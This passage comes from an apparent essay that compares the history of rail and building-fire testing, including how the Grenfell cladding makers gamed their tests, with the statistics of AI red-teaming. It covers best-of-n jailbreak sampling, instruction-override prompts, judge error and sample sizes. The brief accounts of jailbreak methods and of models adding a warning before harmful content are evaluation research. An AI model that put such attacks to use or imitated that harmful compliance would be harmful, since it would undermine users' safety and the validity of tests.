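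Laboratories can reduce a wide spread in their results. According to NIST, D. E. Driscoll of the Watertown Arsenal, a US Army site, showed in 1955 that careful testing and well-maintained machines removed most of the scatter in impact test results. Critics in the 1940s and early 1950s had said the scatter was inherent to the test. ASTM made regular checks of the machines' results compulsory in 1964, some 70 years after Bauschinger's conferences had asked for official checks on impact machines. AI laboratories could start by having each of their judges score the same set of replies before any test begins.

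### Close agreement on a useless number

An interlaboratory study shows how precise a test is, but not whether the test measures anything useful. If every laboratory used a judge that looks only for the word "hibiscus", they could agree almost perfectly. A laboratory measuring glucose can at least compare its result with an accepted reference value, but nobody has such a value for how often a chatbot will leak endings to real customers.

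Railway engineers had met this problem by the time of the Munich conference. Bauschinger reported that tension test results contradicted how rails performed in service on Finnish, Swiss and French railways. Trains subject rails to shocks, whereas a tension test pulls the metal slowly. Laboratories had also been cutting their test bars from the middle of the rail's head, although the outer metal bears the greatest strain and, in cast steel, contains the most dangerous bubbles. Better agreement between laboratories would not have fixed either fault. The conferences therefore made impact tests the main safety test for rails, kept tension tests for further information about the metal, and told laboratories to cut test pieces from the outer part of the rail.

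Some failures remained unexplained. Bars of mild steel sometimes broke without warning in use, yet samples from the ends of the broken bars tested as normal. The conferences asked railways and other users to hand over such bars for study. Fire tests later misled buyers of building products in a similar way about how some materials burned.

The conferences also did not settle how long a rail would last, the question that had troubled the Pennsylvania Railroad. The delegates agreed that a wear test should be as close as possible to real service, but they set the subject aside as too difficult. Realistic tests are often harder to reproduce, so a committee that cares mostly about agreement between laboratories may standardize a less realistic test that is easier to reproduce. For AI models, a fixed list of typed attacks scored by one shared program would probably produce closer agreement than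 letting skilled people attack freely for several hours, even if the free attacks were much more like a determined criminal's.

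## Fire tests that building products were arranged to pass

Plastics consumption grew about fivefold between 1960 and 1974, and manufacturers sold some of the new foams as "self-extinguishing" or "slow burning". The labels came from small-scale tests in which a laboratory held a flame to a strip of foam and watched whether the fire died out. A strip burning on a bench loses most of its heat to the air, but in a burning room the ceiling, walls and hot smoke send heat back to the foam, which can then burn fiercely.

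In 1974 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, declared these descriptions misleading. Twenty-five companies agreed to stop using them unless they were true in actual fires (Slater, *Development of A Data Base for Assessing Plastics Fire Hazards*, 1978). The settlement also called for a hazard alert to the products' users (Building Official and Code Administrator, *Plastics Industry Makes Peace With FTC*, 1974).

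Slater did not accuse the laboratories of cheating. They had developed many of their tests for older materials, which react to heat differently from plastics, and fire research had not kept up with the new products.

### A furnace calibrated with oak

A much larger test had a similar weakness. All four model building codes in the United States used the Steiner tunnel, a furnace in which a 24-foot sample forms the ceiling. A gas flame burns under one end for ten minutes while an observer follows the fire along the sample. Asbestos-cement board scores 0 and red oak scores 100. Building codes generally treated a score of 25 or less as very safe.

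The National Bureau of Standards' *NBS Technical Note 945*, published in 1977, compares these scores with fires in a furnished-size room. A light plastic foam with a score of 22 set the whole room ablaze in 1 minute 20 seconds. A denser, cellulose-based material with a score of 178 took 4 minutes 20 seconds.

The scoring formulas help to explain this. Two of the four in use at the time were:

score = 550 / t, if the fire reached the end of the tunnel within 5.5 minutes

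score = 16.7 × d, if the fire stopped in roughly the first three-quarters of the tunnel

Here t is the time in minutes and d is the distance in metres that the fire travelled beyond the burner's own flame. Oak took 5.5 minutes to burn to the end, which gives 100. On the foam, the fire stopped after about 1.3 metres, which gives 22. The second formula ignores speed. Under a related formula, a fire that spread almost to the end in 33 seconds and then stopped would score 77.5, better than oak. If it went slightly further and passed the end, it would score 1,000. ASTM had adopted a new calculation by 1976 to remove this jump.

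In the room tests, how quickly the fire grew depended more on a material's density than on its tunnel score. The score did roughly match how far fires eventually spread when testers lit a pile of wood in an open corner. But the operators had built their procedure around wood. When smoother windows changed the airflow at one laboratory, its staff put five bricks on the tunnel floor so that flames would again take 5.5 minutes to spread along oak.

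Results also varied between laboratories. When eleven of them tested the same materials, the standard deviation of their flame-spread scores reached 43% of the average. Tighter procedures could have reduced that variation, but the test would still have made a light foam look safer than it was.

Building codes eventually dealt with the problem by requiring that the foam either be covered with a barrier as protective as half an inch of gypsum board or pass a more realistic, full-scale room fire test, according to Lee (1985). The codes also kept the old tunnel score requirement. The Green Science Policy Institute, a campaign group, objects in *New study health and environmental risk in building insulation* that manufacturers add flame-retardant chemicals to reach that score even when the foam will sit behind a barrier, where the chemicals make nobody safer.

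Fire researchers also lacked the kind of field data that crash researchers had. In the 1970s nobody had good records of which plastics burned in people's homes, or how. The National Bureau of Standards began collecting them, and by May 1977 investigators had examined 175 fires, interviewing occupants and taking samples for the laboratory. Slater warned that these fires were not a representative sample.

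### Class 0 and BS 8414

Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, burned in June 2017, and 72 people died. A recent refurbishment had added an outer wall faced with aluminium panels, which had a core of polyethylene, a highly combustible plastic. Behind the panels were a gap and boards of plastic foam insulation.

The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire first found that the panels were the main reason the flames spread so quickly, and that the foam boards contributed. It then investigated how such products came to be used on the building. The inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) covers the fire tests these products underwent.

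English building guidance treated the panels and the insulation differently. For buildings over 18 metres tall, an outer panel could qualify with a rating called Class 0, which combined two small-scale British tests. One measured how far flames spread across a surface, and the other measured how much the surface would feed a growing fire. Because both tests measured how the surface behaved, a panel with plastic between two sheets of metal could do well. An older polyethylene panel from Arconic, the maker of the Grenfell panels, did so in 1997.

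Insulation on tall buildings had to be of "limited combustibility", which ruled out plastic foam. But from 2005 the guidance offered an alternative, a large-scale test called BS 8414. In the test, a laboratory builds a complete section of wall several metres high, with its panels, insulation, gaps and fixings, and lights a fire at the bottom.

BS 8414 is far more realistic than a test of a small sample. But as the journalist Peter Apps explains in *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested*, a pass applies only to the wall that the laboratory built, down to the type of rivet and the gaps between panels. If a builder uses the same insulation behind different panels, nobody knows whether the new wall would pass. Similarly, an attack success rate measured on an AI model with a particular filter would apply only to that combination.

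### How Celotex passed at the second attempt

Celotex made insulation boards from polyisocyanurate, a plastic that gives off cyanide when it burns. In 2013 it renamed an existing board RS5000 to sell it for high-rise buildings. Its market research had shown that a rival, Kingspan, was using a single BS 8414 pass to sell insulation for many kinds of wall.

In November 2013 the product manager, Jonathan Roper, asked colleagues whether the insulation "realistically shouldn't be used behind most cladding panels", because it would burn in a fire. Management decided to continue.

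In February 2014 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a British testing house, tested a wall with the insulation behind cement-fibre panels. The panels cracked, flames got into the cavity behind them, and the wall failed.

Celotex tried again in May, and the wall passed. The company had used thicker panels with narrower gaps between them, and had put 6 mm boards of fire-resistant magnesium oxide behind the panels in two places.

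The added boards were easy to spot. The panels covering them were orange instead of white and differed in thickness from the rest, and BRE staff had photographed the test wall before lighting the fire. The text of BRE's report nevertheless did not mention the boards, although the report included a photograph of workers taking the wall apart in which the boards were clearly visible.

Celotex launched RS5000 in August 2014 as suitable for buildings above 18 metres. The company did not mention the magnesium oxide in its marketing, and it disclosed only in the small print that the test applied to a whole wall. It then obtained a certificate from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors. The inspector who approved the insulation for Grenfell Tower later looked at that certificate.

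Witnesses disagreed about what BRE knew. Celotex employees said they had discussed the boards with the manager of BRE's burn hall, who firmly denied it. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for 'systematic dishonesty' by inquiry report* says the Inquiry concluded that BRE was "complicit" in the deception.

Celotex has since pointed out that a laboratory repeated the May test after the fire without the magnesium oxide boards and the wall passed, and that the staff involved have left the company. The repeat suggests that the boards may have been unnecessary, since the thicker panels and narrower gaps could have been enough. Similarly, some of the cars that Daihatsu specially prepared for tests turned out to have counterparts on the road that were lawful. But Celotex did not have the result of the repeat test in 2014, and even an honest pass would have shown only that the insulation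 was acceptable in one design of wall.

### Kingspan's nine-year-old pass

The test that had inspired Celotex took place in 2005, when Kingspan's phenolic foam insulation, K15, passed BS 8414 behind panels of cement particle board. Those panels were not weatherproof, so nobody would have built that wall on a real tower. Kingspan hoped that BRE would write a report extending the result to other walls with non-combustible panels. BRE never did, but Kingspan still advertised K15 for wider use.

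In 2006 the company changed K15 by perforating the foil on the outside and using more blowing agent, the chemical that makes the foam expand. A wall containing the new foam failed a test in December 2007, even though its outer panels were solid aluminium. An internal document described the fire as a "raging inferno" and recorded that the foam kept burning by itself. Another test failed in 2008. Kingspan kept selling the new foam on the basis of the 2005 test of the old foam.

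Kingspan also collected certificates. In 2009 LABC certified that K15 "can be considered a material of limited combustibility", which was false. The certificate's author told the Inquiry that Kingspan had misled him. A Kingspan manager explained in an email how the company had obtained it: "we threw every bit of fire test data we could at him". According to Apps, Kingspan decided that certificates like these meant it could stop testing.

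In 2014 the National House Building Council (NHBC), which employs building inspectors, demanded better evidence. Kingspan resumed testing and passed in July, but with a trial version of K15 that was not on the market. When the NHBC threatened to stop accepting K15 on tall buildings, Kingspan threatened to sue for libel, and the NHBC backed down.

K15's Class 0 rating had a similar origin. Kingspan had removed the foil from the foam and tested the foil alone.

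Kingspan now accepts that it should have repeated the 2005 test after changing the product, and that it should have disclosed its use of trial versions in March and July 2014. It withdrew the 2005 test in October 2020. It also says that K15 made up about 5% of the insulation bought for Grenfell Tower, that the contractors used it without the company's knowledge, and that none of its failings contributed to the fire. The Inquiry agrees that the tower contained little K15, but it investigated Kingspan because the company's methods had encouraged others in the insulation business to behave unethically. Celotex is the obvious example. To compete honestly, it would have had to find a wall that really passed or give up the high-rise market.

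### Arconic's riveted and folded panels

Arconic's panel, Reynobond 55 PE, had a 3 mm core of polyethylene between two 0.5 mm sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet it to a wall as a flat sheet or, as on Grenfell Tower, hang it on hidden rails after a fabricator had folded it into a shallow tray called a cassette.

The European fire test for such products requires the laboratory to test a panel as builders will use it. Its grades run from A, the best, to F. In December 2004 a French testing organization, CSTB, tested one set of riveted panels and one cassette for Arconic. The riveted panels received a B. CSTB stopped the cassette test after 14 minutes because the fire was producing too much heat.

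Arconic expected the cassette to do better because it has fewer exposed edges, but later results leave little doubt that it was the worse design. Fabricators have to cut grooves in the aluminium to fold it, which exposes more of the plastic. The folded edges can also catch molten polyethylene, and the metal skins can bend away from the core because no rivets hold them.

| CSTB tests | Riveted panels | Cassettes |
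|---|---|---|
| 2004 | B | Stopped early, no grade |
| 2010 | B | Not tested |
| 2011 | Not tested | Stopped early, then E on a small-flame test |
| 2013 | C | Stopped early, E |
| 2014 | C | E |
| 2015 | C | E |

Arconic dismissed the first cassette result as a "rogue" and advertised the panel as class B in either form. Claude Wehrle, a senior member of its technical team, argued in a written statement that the result came from a single sample and was not a valid classification. The European procedure does require at least three, but the Inquiry replied that a company that believed the result was a fluke would have tested more cassettes. Arconic did not do so until 2011.

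Even the riveted panels' B rating is doubtful. In a 2016 email, Wehrle described the company as "arranging" the test wall to pass. The laboratory had left a 50 mm gap behind the panel, whereas later tests used a more realistic 20 mm. The Inquiry could not determine exactly how Arconic had manipulated the test or how much the gap mattered.

To sell the panel for British housing, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier. The certificate, issued in January 2008, covered riveted panels and cassettes without distinguishing between them, and stated that they "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". Nobody had put this panel through the Class 0 tests. The BBA relied on Class 0 results for a version with a fire-retardant core and on the European B for the riveted panels. Arconic withheld the cassette result, although its contract required it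 to hand over all available test data.

Internal emails show that employees understood the problem. In 2010 Wehrle wrote that the cassettes' failure to reach B had to stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". A year later he noted that some countries had already ruled out the cassettes, but that elsewhere "we can still work with national regulations who are not as restrictive". By 2016 Arconic was telling its French sales staff to offer only the fire-retardant version, but it gave no such instruction for Britain.

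In February 2014 Wehrle told the sales staff that all versions of the polyethylene panel were now grade E. That April, Arconic's British saleswoman sent the old certificate, without comment, to the firm installing the Grenfell cladding.

Arconic argued that whoever designs a wall must make sure that its materials are suitable. It said that the panel could be safe in a properly designed building, that the way Grenfell used it was "entirely peculiar", and that the company was entitled to expect British rules to keep buildings safe. The Inquiry accepted that designers have this responsibility, but they could not meet it without the results that Arconic was hiding. Arconic also claimed that CSTB published its results openly. But the earliest European grade for the panel that the Inquiry could find on CSTB's website dated from December 2014, and a British architect would have had little reason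 to look there.

### Why the checks failed

BRE, the BBA and LABC were supposed to provide independent assurance, but they depended on the manufacturers for both business and information. The Inquiry found that BRE had "sacrificed rigorous application of principle to its commercial interests", as Housing Today reported. The Inquiry also criticized the BBA for an "ingrained willingness" to accommodate customers and the NHBC for being unwilling to upset its own customers.

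The BBA let its clients decide what it would assess. Arconic persuaded it to certify the panel as it left the factory, a flat sheet that a fabricator had to work on before it could be used. Wehrle reviewed drafts of the certificate and proposed wording, which the BBA accepted each time. The BBA asked BRE for advice on the fire performance of the panel's back face, then decided it did not need the advice.

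The BBA trusted manufacturers just as much in its later checks. Its inspectors normally visited factories every six months, following a plan agreed with the manufacturer. They looked at how the factory made the product, but reviewing fire tests was not part of their job. For the Arconic panel, the BBA skipped the initial inspection and relied on CSTB's monitoring. Every three years, an office-based reviewer asked whether there was any new information. In the review that began in October 2013, the BBA wrote to Arconic at least twelve times without getting what it needed. According to Apps, the BBA eventually relied on information from the company's website.

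The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which monitors certifiers, might have noticed these habits. It too left a great deal to trust.

Buyers saw only summaries, because CSTB's full reports were confidential to the customer who had paid for them. A designer reading the BBA certificate had to study several technical paragraphs to see that the Class 0 evidence came from a different panel, and could not learn about the failed cassette test at all. Some information in the certificate was also lost. The BBA intended it to cover three colours, but Arconic used it to sell every colour, including the silver on Grenfell Tower.

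A better fire test would not have solved most of these problems. The European test detected the danger of the cassettes in 2004, and BS 8414 detected the danger of Kingspan's new foam in 2007. In both cases the manufacturer owned the result and could keep it secret. An AI developer that pays for private red-teaming is in the same position unless a regulator or a contract gives someone else the right to see failed tests and a way to learn that they took place.

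### What has changed since the fire

In December 2018 England banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall, so a manufacturer can no longer get plastic foam onto those walls by passing the BS 8414 fire test. In March 2025 the government also removed Class 0 from its fire guidance, leaving the European grades.

Decisions about older buildings still depend on large-scale tests. Kingspan says a government-sponsored code introduced in January 2022 supports leaving its K15 insulation in place if builders installed the wall correctly, a BS 8414 pass backs the design and a fire engineer agrees. Owners would otherwise have to strip many walls that may be safe. But their engineers need to know exactly what each laboratory tested.

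Reform of testing and certification has been slower. The Inquiry recommended that every certificate include the test reports behind it and that manufacturers give a regulator each product's full test history. Those requirements would have exposed the cassette result. In February 2025 the government published proposals for stricter regulation of construction products, many of which require new legislation.

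Kingspan hired a law firm, Eversheds Sutherland, to review its British insulation business, and says that an audit in January 2024 found that it had carried out all the firm's recommendations. Kingspan chose and paid the auditor, which weakens the audit as evidence. The recommendations include an anonymous hotline for employees and manuals for testing and marketing. The hotline could be valuable, because insiders helped to expose both Daihatsu and Volkswagen.

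### What an inquiry can find out

Crash researchers could not tell whether the old side test had led carmakers to neglect their doors. But the Grenfell Tower Inquiry could read employees' messages to each other from the time, so it could establish who knew about a failed test, when they knew, and what they told customers afterwards.

Getting this evidence took years. Arconic argued that a French law against disclosing commercial information to foreign proceedings prevented it from handing over many documents. British police eventually obtained them through European legal orders. Wehrle and two colleagues living abroad refused to testify even after the French government said it believed the law did not apply, though the government could not promise them immunity from prosecution.

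The Inquiry still found that Wehrle had deliberately misled the BBA, because the documents left it in no doubt. When the BBA asked for test data on the back of the panel, Wehrle sent results for a solid aluminium sheet. The Inquiry did not decide whether this was further concealment or whether Wehrle honestly believed that the similar coatings made the results relevant.

The Inquiry found serious dishonesty at all three of the manufacturers it examined most closely, but an inquiry into one fire cannot establish how common such conduct is. Two of the three came to its attention because their products were on the building that burned, and the third because of how it had marketed its insulation. In a random sample, the same result would be strong evidence that at least a third or so of the industry behaved this way, but with companies selected like this, the true share could be much lower. Estimating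 it would require selecting products at random, obtaining every test their makers had ever commissioned, and comparing the tested specimens with what builders were buying.

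## How far red-teaming results can be compared today

Even if buyers could see every test of two AI models, they might not know which model was safer, because attack success rates can differ for reasons unrelated to the models. Buyers of cladding had a different problem, since they could not see the fire tests that products had failed.

Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, set out two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity (conceptual coherence), and the tests must measure that quantity accurately (measurement validity). A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

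Testers have to decide on the threat model, the range of harmful requests and what counts as a harmful reply before they attack a model. The attack success rate then estimates a probability, much as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates how a country will vote.

### One attempt against 392

In 2023 Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Their method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The older method adds a string of characters to each request and refines it over 500 steps. The researchers then took a single reply. The new method leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The researchers tried 49 combinations of settings, took eight replies from each, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising of the 392 replies.

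If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A method that succeeds on 1% of tries (p) has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (k). Enough tries can therefore give a method that rarely works a nearly perfect score. The 89% and the 31% measure different things, so they don't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment to find out whether the settings mattered. With one reply per request, about 20% of requests succeeded at almost every setting. With the best of 49 replies, the success rate rose with the temperature. To see how both can be true, suppose a model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80. Its success rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If the model instead has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each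 try, the rate is still 20% with one try but nearly 100% with 49. Higher temperatures moved Llama 2 some way from the first pattern towards the second.

Repetition also explains some of the apparent power of sophisticated jailbreaks. A large study by Chu and colleagues tried each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 times per request but tried the unaltered request only once. On the smallest Llama 2 model, the unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, and most had scored below 60%. A jailbreak that succeeds no more often than repeated unaltered requests adds little, though these figures are only roughly comparable because the two teams used slightly different judges.

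A protocol can prevent this confusion by fixing the number of tries, or by requiring researchers to report the success rate after one, ten and a hundred tries. The confusion usually can't be corrected afterwards, because few researchers keep records detailed enough to recalculate the rate, and many papers don't explain how they calculated it.

### "Harmful" requests that were harmless

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI providers, ten for each of 16 categories. One adult-content request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues could find no reasonable reading of the policies that an answer would violate. In some categories, 80% to 94% of tries with the plain requests had been counted as successes, which made the models look dangerously compliant.

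They then checked the ten requests about political activities against the text of OpenAI's policy. One clearly asked for something the policy forbids, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. Several merely asked whether the model could do something, such as generate policy proposals for a candidate. Llama 3 responded to that request by asking for more details. It refused the one request that was clearly forbidden. The original study had nevertheless concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were most vulnerable to requests about political activities.

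The classification is Chouldechova and colleagues' own, and other readers might classify some of the seven borderline cases differently. But harmless requests affect how models rank as well as inflating their scores. A model that answers them gets a worse result than one that refuses, so a ranking based on them partly rewards models for being unhelpful.

Scores are also hard to compare between categories of harm, because nobody calibrates how hard the requests are. A model may score worse on hate speech than on crime only because the crime requests were cruder and easier to recognize. If the requests were a fair sample of what users send, the comparison would at least show how often each kind of harm occurs in practice.

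### How two equally safe models score 46% and 60%

Even with the right requests and the same number of tries, the judge can distort the result. Two kinds of error matter. The hit rate is the share of harmful replies that the judge correctly flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. On average,

reported rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

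Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful replies to half of the attacks, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. These are the counts behind their figures, for 100 replies per system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful replies the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless replies the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
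| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The two systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both, but system B looks much worse because the judge misses more harmful replies on A and wrongly flags more harmless ones on B.

Judge errors can shift a reported rate by at most the share of replies the judge gets wrong, which happens when every error points the same way. A judge that misjudges 20% of replies could score either of these systems anywhere from 30% to 70%. With such a judge, only a gap of more than 40 percentage points is certain to reflect a real difference, leaving aside chance variation in the replies. Judge errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one FAR.AI found between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, but they could easily explain a lead of ten points.

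Testers can do better than this limit if they know the judge's error rates, because they can turn the formula round:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 50%. For B it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), also 50%. To use this formula, people have to label a separate sample of replies from each system. A single accuracy figure for the judge, or one measured on a third system, isn't enough.

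In some published results, the ranking of two models reverses when the judge changes, which looks like judge error. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked two Claude models and measured success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a judge based on ChatGPT. They also noticed that both kinds of judge often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe replies as compliance.

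A judge's error rate can also vary with the attack. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to a request, and the garbled replies that result can lead a judge to count a failed attack as a success. HarmBench, a widely used test, fixes the length of replies because its developers found that measured success fell as replies got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge errors caused the drop, since adding words to the end of a harmful reply rarely makes it harmless. They conclude that "standardization of the experimental setup is not enough".

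### What a clean result rules out

A test with no successful attacks seems easier to interpret, but its value depends on how many attacks the testers tried. Suppose a model fails on a share p of the requests from which the test draws, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that n trials all come out clean is

(1 − p)^n

Testers usually want this chance to be at most 5%, so that a model as bad as p would rarely pass by luck. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

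n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the results for a range of failure rates.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Showing that a model's failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. With 95% confidence, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n. Passing all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a popular test set, rules out a rate above 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

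Ranking two models takes many more trials than checking one. Testers need about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% failure rate. AdvBench has only a 23% chance of detecting that difference. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so none of them would detect it reliably. Seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

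### Faults too rare for a fixed test

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change a regulator's mind. Suppose a model either fails at rate p or is half as bad, and the regulator at first considers both equally likely. After n clean trials,

odds in favour of the safer possibility = ((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))^n

If a model never fails in 520 trials, the result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1. A single failure would still favour the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because a model with the higher rate should fail about five times. But if testers can reproduce that failure, it also proves that the model can give the harmful reply, and no number of clean trials can disprove that.

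A clean result is much weaker evidence against rarer faults. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the practical maximum. At a failure rate of about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, 100,000 clean trials would raise the odds that the model is safe to only 2 to 1, and at lower rates the odds would rise even less. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would want odds of 100 to 1. Reaching those odds takes 915 clean trials for a failure rate of 1%, but about 92,000 for a rate of 0.01%.

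Kaur doesn't claim that requests about, say, biological weapons fall below this boundary, because nobody has good figures for how often models fail on them. A bigger budget lowers the boundary, and a stricter judge that counts borderline replies as failures can raise the measured failure rate enough for an affordable test to be informative. For faults that stay below the boundary, a longer list of similar requests would add little, and regulators would need a different kind of evidence.

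### Attacks that tell safe models from unsafe ones

Choosing better attacks can take much less effort than running more of them. An attack's value as a test depends on how differently it performs against models that have the fault and models that don't. Suppose a team of attackers breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team then fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, so if the odds were even beforehand, one failed campaign makes them 9 to 1 that a new model is acceptable. A fixed list whose requests succeed 0.1% of the time on an unsafe model, and half as often on an acceptable one, would need about 4,400 trials without a success to give the same odds.

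| Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Odds that a model is acceptable after one failed campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | Even |

All three attacks succeed equally often against unsafe models, so their success rates would not distinguish them. The last one breaks almost every model, and its failure against a particular model is due to chance.

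These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Testers can estimate the first by attacking a reference model they know has the fault. Kaur notes that large developers often build such models but rarely publish how often their attacks succeed on them. To estimate the second, testers need a model they already know is acceptable, which is partly what they are trying to establish. If they know only that the second percentage is at most 30%, they can still calculate the minimum weight to give a failed attack, in this case odds of 7 to 1.

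### When trials are not independent

The sample sizes above assume that each trial tells testers something new. Many test sets contain groups of requests that somebody produced from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough equivalent number of independent trials:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of requests per group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If AdvBench's 520 requests came in groups of 25 with a modest ρ of 0.1, they would provide as much information as about 153 independent trials. A test with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 2%.

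Results are also hard to compare when some count requests and others count replies. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave harmful replies to 4 of 328 test requests. It sampled five replies to each request, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of requests that sometimes get a harmful reply, but not the share of replies that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

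Adaptive attackers violate the assumption that trials are independent more seriously. Each message they send depends on the last reply, so an expert who sends 100 messages in an afternoon has carried out one trial. Even 299 refusals in a row from such a campaign don't rule out a 1% failure rate. To get a second trial, testers must start again with someone who knows nothing about the first. Few organizations could afford 299 such campaigns, but they may not need that many, because a few campaigns that distinguish safe from unsafe models well can be more informative than thousands of fixed requests.

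Real attackers don't choose requests at random from the test's list either. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot withstands 299 attacks in English but reveals any ending to a customer who asks in Portuguese. The measured failure rate is zero, but an attacker who discovers the gap will succeed every time. As Kaur points out, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in actual use unless somebody can show that the test resembles that use.

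Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users and found that the tests were worded quite differently from the queries. This is to be expected, since most users aren't attacking anything. Comparing the tests with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them, whereas crash researchers had accident records.

### Three institutes and one model

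AI testing has come closest to an interlaboratory study in a series of joint exercises by the government institutes that now form NAAIMES. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used existing tests of its abilities, with no attacks, to learn whether separate teams would get the same results. ASTM requires at least six laboratories for an interlaboratory study, twice as many as took part. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

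| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The Singaporean and American teams' first mathematics scores differed by more than five percentage points, even though both teams had given the model the same worked examples. They shared their code, read each other's transcripts, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted answers and how long replies could be. Once they aligned both, the gap shrank to less than two points.

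Debugging could not remove the differences in the reading scores, because the teams had instructed the model differently. The American team had spent more time refining its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two gave only basic instructions. All three scores were correct, but they measured the model under different conditions. If small details of procedure can move a primary-school mathematics score by five points, attack success rates from two laboratories deserve at least as much suspicion, because testers have more choices to make when they attack a model.

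### Ten languages and a lenient judge

The second exercise, which ended in early 2025, did include attacks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from several countries tested two open models in up to ten languages. One part used 251 prompts designed to make a model ignore its instructions, for example by revealing a password. Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes checked an AI judge's verdicts in languages their staff knew.

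The judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, including Japanese, where it disagreed on 18.9%. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every language in which the institutes tested them, except English. Often the model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge passed the reply because of the warning.

Japan's institute published enough detail to show how an automated judge's errors affect a comparison. It examined 400 replies from each of two models to ordinary harmful requests. People found 81 of the first model's replies unacceptable, and the judge flagged 41 of those. They found 30 of the second model's replies unacceptable, and the judge flagged 11. The judge raised no false alarms for either model. The first model was 2.7 times as likely as the second to give an unacceptable reply by the human count, but 3.7 times as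 likely by the judge's count. The judge caught a smaller share of the second model's unacceptable replies, but with only 30 of them, the difference might be chance. The human labellers could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have inflated their agreement with it.

The choice of language mattered even more. In the Japanese institute's own runs, attempts to override the models' instructions succeeded 26% of the time against one model and 23% against the other with English prompts, but 64% and 33% with Japanese prompts. A buyer who saw only the English results would have thought the two models about equally safe.

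Human labellers also disagreed. One reply described ways to disable copyright protection in both its English and French versions, but only the French labeller thought it detailed enough to act on. The Malay translation of another request replaced "forge" with the milder "copy". A request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada.

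Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers working in English and French need a shared definition of harm but different requests, suited to each language. Using an identical procedure in every country would therefore not make red-teaming results comparable. But using different versions makes the test harder to standardize, because somebody has to show that they are equally difficult.

### Agents that succeed on some attempts

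In July 2025 the network tested agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with software tools. One part of the testing covered fraud and leaks of private information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human labellers judged one model to have behaved safely on an average of 46% of tasks across the languages, and the other on 23%.

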